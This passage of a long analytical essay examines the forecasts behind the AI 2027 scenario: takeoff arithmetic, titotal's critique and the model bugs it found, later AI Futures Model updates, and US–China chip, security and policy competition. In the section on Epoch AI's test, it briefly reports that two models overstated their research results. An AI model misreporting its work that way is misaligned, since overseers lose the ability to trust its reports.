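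(19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 25/250) ÷ ln(250/25) = 0.76 × 0.9 ÷ 2.303 ≈ 0.30 years,

or 3.6 months, which agrees with the published median. *Takeoff Forecast* describes the multiplier as rising exponentially "over time". If it rose with the calendar instead of with the research completed, the step would take only 2.3 months, so the published result fits a multiplier that rises with progress.

The range around 19 years matters far more than the interpolation. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80 percent range of 2.3 to 380 years of human work. The same formula reduces 2.3 years to 13 days and 380 years to almost six years. Their printed upper limit of 56 years for this step is probably a mistake, because it doesn't follow from 380 years of work and conflicts with their own forecast of a 90 percent chance of reaching the milestone by 2034.

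The 19 years come from a chain of guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that humanity needs the equivalent of 10 years of research, at the 2025 rate, to build an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and another five to match the best researcher. This multiplies total effort by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next step is by definition twice as large, so total effort must grow by that factor twice, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19. If matching the best researcher takes 10 years, the same reasoning gives 60 years of research and a step that lasts 11 months.

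### Guessing the multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders make programming about 100 times faster. Since experiments still take time, they estimate that algorithmic progress speeds up only fivefold. Most of that gain comes from running smaller experiments, catching errors early and concentrating the company's chips on one project at a time.

The forecasters estimated the multiplier for a superhuman researcher in three ways. Multiplying together all the separate improvements they could think of gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. Two calculations from surveys gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25.

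The surveys were very small. Six AI safety researchers estimated how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down. Eight friends of the forecasters, who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, compared a company full of its best researchers with one full of median researchers, and their median estimate was that the first would progress 6.25 times as fast. Five current or former employees of leading companies were asked about working with 30 fast AI copies of everyone. Both survey calculations use the same factor of 2.5 for researcher quality, which comes from the eight friends, so the agreement between the calculations is weaker evidence than it looks. If the multipliers were half as large throughout, every step would take twice as long.

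Other researchers doubt that the loop would speed up at all. The disagreement is partly about a quantity called r, the number of times AI research ability doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of ability comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, while progress slows if r is below 1 unless the company adds compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implies an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model inspired theirs, estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2.

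Davidson mainly measures how much less compute a newer algorithm needs to match an older one. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses abilities that the older algorithm could never have reached with any amount of compute. They compare this to chess, where no amount of study would make Magnus Carlsen as good as the best computer programs. The objection is reasonable, but they don't offer a number to use instead.

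Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that r is probably near or below 1, once one counts the need for data and for compute to run experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues in a July 2026 report listed in its *The future of AI* that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a runaway loop even after AI does all the research. Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so even a million virtual researchers couldn't run them all at once.

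Another objection is that if AI can't speed up a task that takes a tenth of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better judgement reduces how much of the slow work a company needs to do. For example, choosing experiments better could double what a company learns from each one, even if running them takes just as long.

The model leaves out growth in compute and treats the multipliers as known. Its median date for superintelligence is April 2028, a little over a year after the superhuman coder and four months later than in the story's race ending. The 80 percent range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

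### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, based on its code as well as its text. The critique focused mainly on the accelerating growth curve, in which each doubling of the AI's time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon by the end of 2028, whether the starting horizon is 15 minutes or a billionth of a second.

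Another reader tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date stayed in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the chance that growth is already accelerating. That is fair, but users of the original code had to remember to make the second change themselves.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress was about 66 percent faster in early 2025 than in 2022, yet Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster. Nor did the method called benchmarks and gaps use its own benchmark curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates they had entered by hand. A graph of accelerating horizons that the team had shared as *AI 2027*'s prediction didn't come from the model either, as Lifland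 confirmed.

The critique also makes the more general point that there was little data. METR had measured 11 models, and many curves fit 11 points closely. titotal drew six, each with a plausible rationale, and the resulting forecasts for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

The team replied in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It agreed with the point about multiple curves and admitted that a bug explained much of the poor fit with the past. A multiplier of 1 means AI gives no help, so the code was supposed to increase only the part above 1, but it increased the whole multiplier. For a multiplier going from 1.1 to 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06.

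Fixing this bug alone delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about nine months. The corrections, together with changes Lifland had made in May, moved his median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30 percent. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had suggested many of the May changes, and the team paid him and titotal $500 each.

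The team defended the idea of accelerating growth and said it should have given it a probability above 45 percent. An AI better than people at everything would beat them at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. Long tasks also draw repeatedly on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that acquires these skills should improve at all long tasks together.

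titotal had doubted this because AIs learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. The argument about infinity is also weaker than it seems, because it doesn't reveal when the acceleration begins. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves written that horizons might never become infinite under METR's definition, which counts absolute success and not success relative to people.

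titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. The team answered that people have to make decisions about the future anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who must guess how likely AI is to transform the profession before the degree pays off. This is a good reason to build models. It is a weaker reason to trust a particular date, when fixing known errors moved that date by more than two years.

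The errors matter less for the story than for the model because the story's date followed Kokotajlo's early median, as Lifland told AXRP. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since said that the team worked on the story and the models in parallel for months and used the timelines model mostly as a check. Lifland estimates that the model took about 5 percent as much effort as the story. The team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. They also sent the model's write-up to reviewers of the story's later drafts, but Lifland thinks almost none of them looked at it. The model adds little independent support for the story's date.

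### The AI Futures Model

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with one, the AI Futures Model. It simulates a leading company's compute, staff and software together. Readers can change the numbers on a website.

The simulation has three stages. In the first, AIs take over more of the company's programming as effective compute grows, until they reach the Automated Coder milestone. The second stage tracks AIs' research taste until they match the best human researcher. In the third, AIs improve themselves without people.

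If research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even without more chips. If it doesn't, progress slows until the company can build more data centres. In some simulations the takeoff lasts a few months, and in others the acceleration stops.

With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted it in 2032. Overall, the forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later. Most of the change came from a new way of estimating how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In the old model, the speed-up rose smoothly towards its final value as the milestone approached. The new model calculates it from the coding that AIs and people can do together and the compute available for experiments, which gives a much smaller speed-up early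 on. The group says this modelling change mattered more than any new evidence about AI.

With Lifland's settings, the model predicted Automated Coder in late 2030, but he moved his forecast to 2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of Automated Coder, and a 60 percent chance within three years. Kokotajlo thought the model was the best available, but trusted it less on takeoff than on the date of automated coding.

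The new model kept the assumption that most affected the old model's forecasts, the rate at which doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing only this rate could move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The note suggests that the time horizon is probably too poorly defined to settle the rate, and that direct measurements of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range. METR's simpler model treats coding and research taste as a single skill and doesn't forecast takeoff.

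### The 2026 updates

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again. Lifland's median for Automated Coder went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's moved by a similar amount. New models had stayed on the faster trend in time horizons, and METR's revised measurements made that trend steeper. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his assumed doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

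Until August, the AI Futures Project relied on time horizons alone to estimate how far away Automated Coder is. It then added two other methods. Its preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

In a simple version of the calculation, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that full automation would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times. He assumed that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months. It must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, full automation would arrive in May 2028.

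This calculation is less sensitive to its inputs than extending the time-horizon trend. If the present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound, the projected date for Automated Coder would slip by less than two years, to spring 2030. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, Automated Coder would arrive in late 2027. The full model gives somewhat different results because it lets the gain grow faster as AI approaches full automation.

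The other new measure is revenue. The group compared the leading AI developer's revenue with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and scores were rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. They then guessed how much a company would be earning when it had just automated coding. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company reserves for customers.

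All three methods gave similar dates for Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became slightly more confident, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for every method, and the same model converts those inputs into dates. The group says it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland had looked at results from the simple version before choosing his uplift figures.

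Brendan Halstead, who gave his own forecasts for the first time in August, thought the model's nearly 90 percent chance of Automated Coder by 2035 was too high and lowered it to 80 percent. The model ignores the help AI could give in designing and making chips, so in most simulations he also limited takeoff to a maximum of two, five or ten years. Real research may also have slow steps that the model leaves out, so in a quarter of them he set a minimum of six months.

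The August version also simulates the training of each new model, which makes the simulated takeoff slower. This addition lets the group estimate the effect of policies that limit compute for AI development. Halstead and his colleagues suspect that research involves other such delays that they haven't thought of.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, which can help identify the inputs they disagree about, but their forecasts remained well apart. A reader of the update by Lifland and colleagues pointed out that the forecasts had not moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

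The group's newest forecasts, from November 10, 2026, are earlier again. They have AI able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That is close to the date in the original story, though in between, the group's model had put even coding automation several years later.

### How much AI speeds up research now

These forecasts depend increasingly on current measurements of how much AI helps, and those measurements conflict. According to the AI Futures Project, the median respondent in Anthropic's survey of its own staff said Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, made them 1.25 times as fast. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the average answer was 4 times. The gain above 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and correcting for that gives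 a doubling time of about three and a half months.

Employees of an AI company may well overestimate how much its product helps them. The forecasters point out that the doubling time is still correct if employees exaggerate the gain by the same proportion each time. But some of the apparent growth could come from differences between the surveys. The 2025 figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 2026 figure is a geometric mean, which a few very high answers can pull up.

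METR's productivity study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 times lies between METR's figures and the staff survey. He also considered a private estimate by researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought AI made research staff 1.7 times as productive across all their work, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

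This 1.7 is Greenblatt's estimate for staff productivity. It happens to match the figure that Lifland and colleagues later calculated from METR's examination of Anthropic, but their figure is for the overall pace of AI progress. Despite its wide range, the later figure is better evidence for the forecasts because it is based on what happened to Anthropic's models rather than on what employees felt.

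None of these measurements shows whether AI can come up with good research ideas. In August, the AI Futures Project cited early results from P-Zero Research, an Australian organisation, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. P-Zero had not yet published the evaluation.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, Sol achieved 15 percent of its improvement and Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models came closer but still fell short, and they already knew about the method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

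Epoch's result matters most for takeoff. A company can automate its coding with AIs that have few original ideas, as long as people supply the ideas. In the AI Futures Model, the next stage, automating research, then takes longer because the AIs' research taste has further to improve before they can replace the best human researchers.

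## Estimating the contest between the United States and China

The models of AI progress follow one leading company and don't estimate how close its rivals are, though much of the politics in *AI 2027* depends on that distance. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the story, wrote two supplements that quantify the rivalry, one about chips and one about security. The team had no such forecast for how the two governments would behave.

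### China's share of the chips

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. Dean estimates that the world had about 10 million units in March 2025 and will have 100 million by the end of 2027. The total grows by a factor of roughly 2.25 each year, because chip efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.35 and chip production by about 1.65. Packaging and specialised memory limit this growth more than the supply of silicon.

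Dean expects China to keep about 12 percent of the total. To do so, China has to increase its stock tenfold, from 1.2 million units to 12 million, despite a US ban on sales of the best chips. It manages this in the forecast because Washington enforces the ban poorly, which lets smugglers bring in large numbers of chips, and because Chinese factories make more of their own. The Chinese chips are about three years behind Nvidia's. With chips improving by a factor of 1.35 each year, a chip three years behind needs about 2.5 times as much silicon to do the same work.

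The team's documents give several figures for China's share of the world's AI compute. Dean estimates that four large Chinese technology companies owned 9 percent at the end of 2024. He adds half of the chips outside the United States and China, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore, because Chinese companies probably use them. That brings China's share to about 14 percent. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from 15 percent for China and 75 percent for the United States, while the story gives China 10 percent in August 2027. The figures differ partly because owning chips is different from using them, and partly because the documents are inconsistent. Dean has China devoting 20 percent of its compute to advanced AI in one passage and 40 percent in another, though both describe roughly the same period.

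Centralisation matters more to the scenario than China's total compute. In 2024 China's best-known AI company, DeepSeek, had barely 1 percent of the world's compute. Dean assumes that Beijing then merges the country's AI efforts until 90 percent of its compute, or about 12 percent of the world's, serves advanced AI development. America's leading company reaches 20 percent without a merger. China's project is therefore more than half the size of the largest American one, even though China has less than a fifth as many chips as America.

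### From a compute gap to a lag in months

*AI 2027* keeps China three to six months behind through 2028. AI Futures Project defends this by comparing a Chinese national project that has 10 percent of world compute with an American leader that has 15 to 20 percent. The American project is then 1.5 to 2 times as large. The article gives no formula for turning that ratio into months, but Dean's growth rates allow a rough check. He expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4 times a year, so a rival with half as much, growing equally fast, reaches the leader's present level in

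ln 2 ÷ ln 3.4 ≈ 0.57 years,

or about seven months. A ratio of 1.5 gives four months.

Better algorithms shorten the lag if China can copy them. If they contribute as much to progress as compute does, and China learns each new method immediately, the same gaps in compute put it only two to three and a half months behind. Copying takes some time in practice, so three to six months is a reasonable range given the other assumptions.

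The result depends heavily on American companies staying separate. If the US government merged all of America's compute into one project, that project would have 7.5 times as much as China's, and the same formula would put China 20 months behind.

Some critics objected that China has far more engineers. The AI Futures Project replies that talent matters less than compute. In its takeoff model, a research staff a thousand times larger, made up entirely of top researchers, speeds up algorithmic progress only 25-fold, so a Chinese advantage of two to four times "barely even registers". This dismisses the advantage too quickly. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and if each doubling helped equally, each would make research 38 percent faster. Four times as many researchers would then work nearly twice as fast. Part of the 25-fold speedup comes from the researchers' quality rather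 than their number, so the real effect would be smaller, but it wouldn't disappear. The project also argues, more convincingly, that companies constantly learn each other's methods, which makes it hard for either country to keep a large lead in algorithms.

The forecast also depends on when takeoff happens. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. With weak enforcement, America's lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. China also has plenty of electricity, which matters little while chips are scarce but would help a great deal later. So although the project expects America to stay ahead in 2027, it thinks China would be in a strong position if takeoff came in the 2030s.

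### Chinese computing power in 2026

China's overall share of computing has stayed close to the forecast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, compares the AI Futures Project's newer assumption of 11 percent for 2026 with 11.5 percent in Epoch AI's database of chip owners. Epoch's figure measures electrical power, and Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so China's share of computing is probably lower.

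The forecast of one enormous Chinese site has been much less accurate. In *AI 2027*, the protected zone at Tianwan has enough power for the world's largest cluster by mid-2026 and holds 40 percent of China's compute by February 2027, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents on Dean's numbers. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to examine a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI sites in China. They estimated the buildings' power from the rooftop cooling equipment and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it could have installed. They put the campus's compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

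The fictional Tianwan is therefore more than 20 times the size of Horinger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Their method would miss chips in buildings they didn't identify, though a site as large as Tianwan would be hard to hide. They also found two other Chinese sites that may be slightly larger than Horinger.

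Chinese factories supply only a small part of the computing power that Dean's forecast requires. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, while the forecast implies that China will have the equivalent of nearly 5 million H100s by the end of the year. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

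Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Nvidia's computing output will grow to about 100 times Huawei's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and would get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes for it, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

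Foreign chips have kept China competitive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, which Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. At Dean's prices, the difference would buy roughly 80,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents. Renting chips abroad is more important. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in foreign data centres this year and will have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

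The United States now restricts rented chips too, under a rule that took effect on November 19 and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes Washington and American AI companies acting together against rented chips, smuggled chips and the copying of American models, and shows the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end of its estimate.

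Nine months is outside *AI 2027*'s range, and so was the seven months that the AI Futures Project cited in August. The forecasters assumed that Washington would keep enforcing its controls poorly, so they probably overestimated China's strength, though nobody yet knows how well the new rule works. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a visit to a Shanghai AI conference, describes Chinese companies treating the chip shortage as a condition they could manage. Much of the burden was the time engineers had to spend adapting models to Chinese chips.

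Washington could also reverse the trend by allowing more chip exports. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. Forecasts of Chinese compute therefore depend largely on American export policy.

Compute would still matter if American and Chinese models became equally capable. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, which now looks too early. It also argued that the country with more chips would get more economic and strategic benefit from similar models. That fits *AI 2027*, where the number of copies a company can run matters almost as much as how capable each copy is.

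### Protecting the weights and the ideas

If China can't buy or make enough chips, it has a stronger reason to steal. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, estimates whether it could, using five security levels from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the strongest attacker a company can withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
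| SL2 | Professional hackers making low-priority attacks | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months and about 10 professionals |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people |

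Dean makes RAND's scale for the theft of weights more precise and adds a second scale for algorithmic secrets. To reach a level for weights, a company must have a 95 percent chance of stopping the attacker matched to that level from stealing its best model within two months. For secrets, Dean imagines ranking everything the company learned in the past month by usefulness and taking the top ten kilobytes, which is a few pages of text. The company must keep the attacker from getting more than a tenth of that text.

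Secrets are much harder to protect than model weights. The weights fill terabytes on guarded servers, but around 1,000 employees know the important ideas and could repeat many of them from memory. Dean says two terabytes of weights are about a million times larger than one kilobyte of secrets. The actual ratio is two billion, which strengthens his argument.

Dean puts OpenBrain's security for its weights at level 2 until 2026, level 3 by the end of that year, level 4 by August 2027 and level 5 in December. Its secrets are still at level 3 in August. China's security starts far behind but overtakes OpenBrain's in the spring of 2027, because China has already gathered its researchers and chips in one place. The theft in the story happens in February 2027, when OpenBrain can resist criminals but not a state. The levels imply that a serious Chinese attempt could well succeed, but they don't show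 how likely China is to make one.

### How likely is a theft?

Dean drew on a poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen thought no company would reach level 5 without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen thought a government could not get a developer to level 5 within six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority.

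The first result means that 78 percent of respondents thought theft was more likely than not, which is different from a 78 percent chance of theft. It also does not show how likely theft is in 2027 in particular. If the chance of a theft between the poll and the end of 2029 were 80 percent, with the same risk every month, there would be about an even chance of one by the end of February 2027, but less than a 3 percent chance of one during that month.

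In January 2025, ten people answered more detailed questions in an online session. On average, they gave a 47 percent chance that Washington would discover a 2027 theft within a month, and a 42 percent chance that a giant American data centre would reach level 5 before 2028. Both happen in the story. Dean raised the estimates because AI advances so quickly there and the government gets more involved. This is reasonable within the story, but it makes the security timetable more optimistic about America's response than the people he consulted were.

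The number of insiders who pass on secrets is another guess. Dean assumes that 0.5 percent of the 1,000 OpenBrain employees with access to important secrets were compromised in 2024, roughly the rate among leading staff of the Manhattan Project. In 2026, 2,000 employees have access and the rate rises to 1 percent, or 20 people. OpenBrain then limits access to 200 people by August 2027, and one spy remains.

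Respondents to the January poll gave a 51 percent chance that at least one person among 200 carefully chosen researchers on an American government project would be a spy or under coercion, compared with 32 percent for a Chinese project. If each researcher carries the same independent risk, 51 percent implies a risk of about 0.36 percent per person. That is somewhat below Dean's starting figure, but ten people's guesses can't establish the true rate. Even at the lower rate, a company with thousands of staff would find it hard to keep secrets.

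### Copying without a theft

Chinese companies can also benefit from American models through distillation, which Dean's security levels do not cover. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A company can collect those answers as a customer, so even perfect protection of the weights does not prevent distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

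Sources disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. Anthropic argues that they stay close only because of their talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation. It has an interest in this explanation because it sells models that are being distilled and wants tighter controls. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official who considers distillation the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

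China's lag depends partly on which models American companies sell, because Chinese companies can distil those models. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself in 2027, so Chinese companies cannot distil them. If real companies did the same, China would lose this help just as AI research was speeding up, and would have more reason to steal the weights.

### When Washington and Beijing take control

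*AI 2027* assumes that the US government becomes deeply involved only after coding is automated in 2027. In reality, the government began to control models sooner. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had set up a formally voluntary framework under which companies give officials access to models up to 30 days before release.

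These controls cover the release of models, but in *AI 2027* the dangerous models are the ones OpenBrain uses internally for research. A government that reviewed only public releases would miss them, as Britain's AI Security Institute does in the story. Washington has intervened earlier than *AI 2027* predicted, but not in companies' internal use of models, which matters most to the plot. Its military plans are also uneven. The Pentagon adopted a strategy in January 2026 to speed up its use of AI, but The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* criticizes the budget for not reflecting it.

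Beijing, by contrast, merges its AI companies in the story but has not visibly done so in reality. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers an independent explanation. It considers four competing interpretations of China's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

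If that is right, an emergency merger is a poor default assumption. A government that mainly wants useful AI in factories and public services has reasons to keep several companies competing. Beijing could still change course quickly, as it does in the story.

CNAS also questions whether a lead is as decisive as both governments in *AI 2027* believe. It argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence at a reasonable cost, and could sometimes fail to. It lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power, two of which could weaken the country that develops it first: economic growth, control of information, new weapons, loss of control over the AI, and political upheaval at home.

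The disagreement is partly about the length of takeoff, which CNAS does not forecast. Putting AI to use is slow, so it matters more if takeoff is long. CNAS adds that AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight, so neither government would know for certain who was ahead. Officials in *AI 2027* have unusually good information, partly because both sides' spies are so successful.

### Sabotage, Taiwan and treaties

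Dean measures sabotage by how much it reduces a rival's research speed. He expects American cyberattacks to slow DeepCent by 10 percent in August 2027 and 40 percent in December, when its AIs would make research 200 times faster instead of about 330. He expects China to slow OpenBrain by only 3 percent in August and 5 percent in December. The August figure for OpenBrain conflicts with Dean's worked example for that month, in which its multiplier drops from 27.78 to 25, a loss of 10 percent.

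These figures depend on American AIs becoming far better hackers. The ten people in the January poll thought American AIs would need to complete hacking tasks about 23 times as long as Chinese AIs could for the United States to gain one extra month of lead within three months. In the forecast, OpenBrain's advantage is fourfold in August and 50-fold in December. Large-scale sabotage therefore comes only at the end of the race, and the estimate behind it is little more than an informed guess.

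The forecast's treatment of Taiwan is a more serious gap. In the scenario, Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC still supplies more than 80 percent of America's AI chips in August 2027. Chinese hawks urge an attack, but neither published ending includes an invasion, and the compute forecast assumes that TSMC's factories keep running. A reader commenting on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* argues that China could bring itself roughly level in compute by cutting off this supply, which would leave neither country with a lead it could use to work on safety. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a rival scenario, TSMC is destroyed and both countries spend more than four years building replacement factories.

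Dean expects the world to make 60 million of its 100 million H100-equivalents in 2027 alone, so losing TSMC at the start of that year would greatly hold back American companies. But by his numbers, the United States would still have roughly six times as many chips as China, with 75 percent of the existing stock against 12 percent, and China would need years of domestic production to catch up. An attack would therefore make more sense for a government that expected a long contest than for one that expected superintelligence within a year.

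The real governments have moved faster on treaties than those in *AI 2027*, where American diplomats first consider arms control in August 2027. The two leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that a September summit had produced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. After the leaders met again in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

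Talks are still a long way from limits on training or inspections of data centres. *AI 2027* suggests that China wants a treaty because it is losing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues instead, citing Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union, that Beijing wants arms control so that it can cheat while the United States obeys the rules. China would propose agreements under either explanation, so its proposals are poor evidence for one over the other. Its willingness to accept inspections would be much better evidence.

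CNAS recommends that the United States talk to China and also prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. In *AI 2027*, only China and Russia try to steal a leading model. A scenario in which China led would need to include American spies trying to steal China's model and American officials becoming newly interested in a treaty.

### How well do the authors understand Chinese leaders?

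Chinese readers had access to *AI 2027* from the start. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese sources about four Western essays on advanced AI. More than 20 covered *AI 2027*, and their total readership was probably over a million. Across all four essays, 85 percent of the sources took no position on the essays' arguments.

Only 60 percent of the sources on *AI 2027* mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to the scenario. One widely read account published a timeline that left out all the events in China. AI Frontiers attributes such omissions mostly to self-censorship by writers and editors, and partly to readers' greater interest in technology. Discussion was franker on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where some users objected to China's role as the antagonist and others dismissed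 the forecast as close to science fiction.

This reception is weak evidence about the Chinese government's position. In May 2026, AI Frontiers found no coherent official account of transformative AI, which fits CNAS's view better than the story's picture of a state already committed to a race. But leaders can make decisions in private that Chinese bloggers would not necessarily know about.

The short biographies of *AI 2027*'s five authors mention AI research, forecasting and policy, but no expertise in Chinese politics. The scenario's Chinese leaders reason much like its American ones. Both see the same intelligence explosion, conclude that small gaps in AI capability are decisive, and consider force. This is a natural way to write about a race, and forecasters can't interview China's top leader, but it risks attributing to Chinese leaders the beliefs of people who work on AI in California.

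Evidence from China suggests concerns that the story leaves out. The Chinese specialists and officials who met Asia Society's visitors resented export controls and American blacklists more than tariffs, and the goodwill gesture they most often asked for was to remove companies from those lists. The United States could offer this as part of a bargain long before either country was ready to limit AI itself. In DigiChina's *Forum*, specialists at a Stanford-based project discuss Xi Jinping's speech to the same Shanghai conference, and one reading is that Xi has become more worried about AI behaving unpredictably. But in an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal, human control also meant preserving people's own judgement and power, a broader worry than the fear of superintelligence that dominates Western debate.

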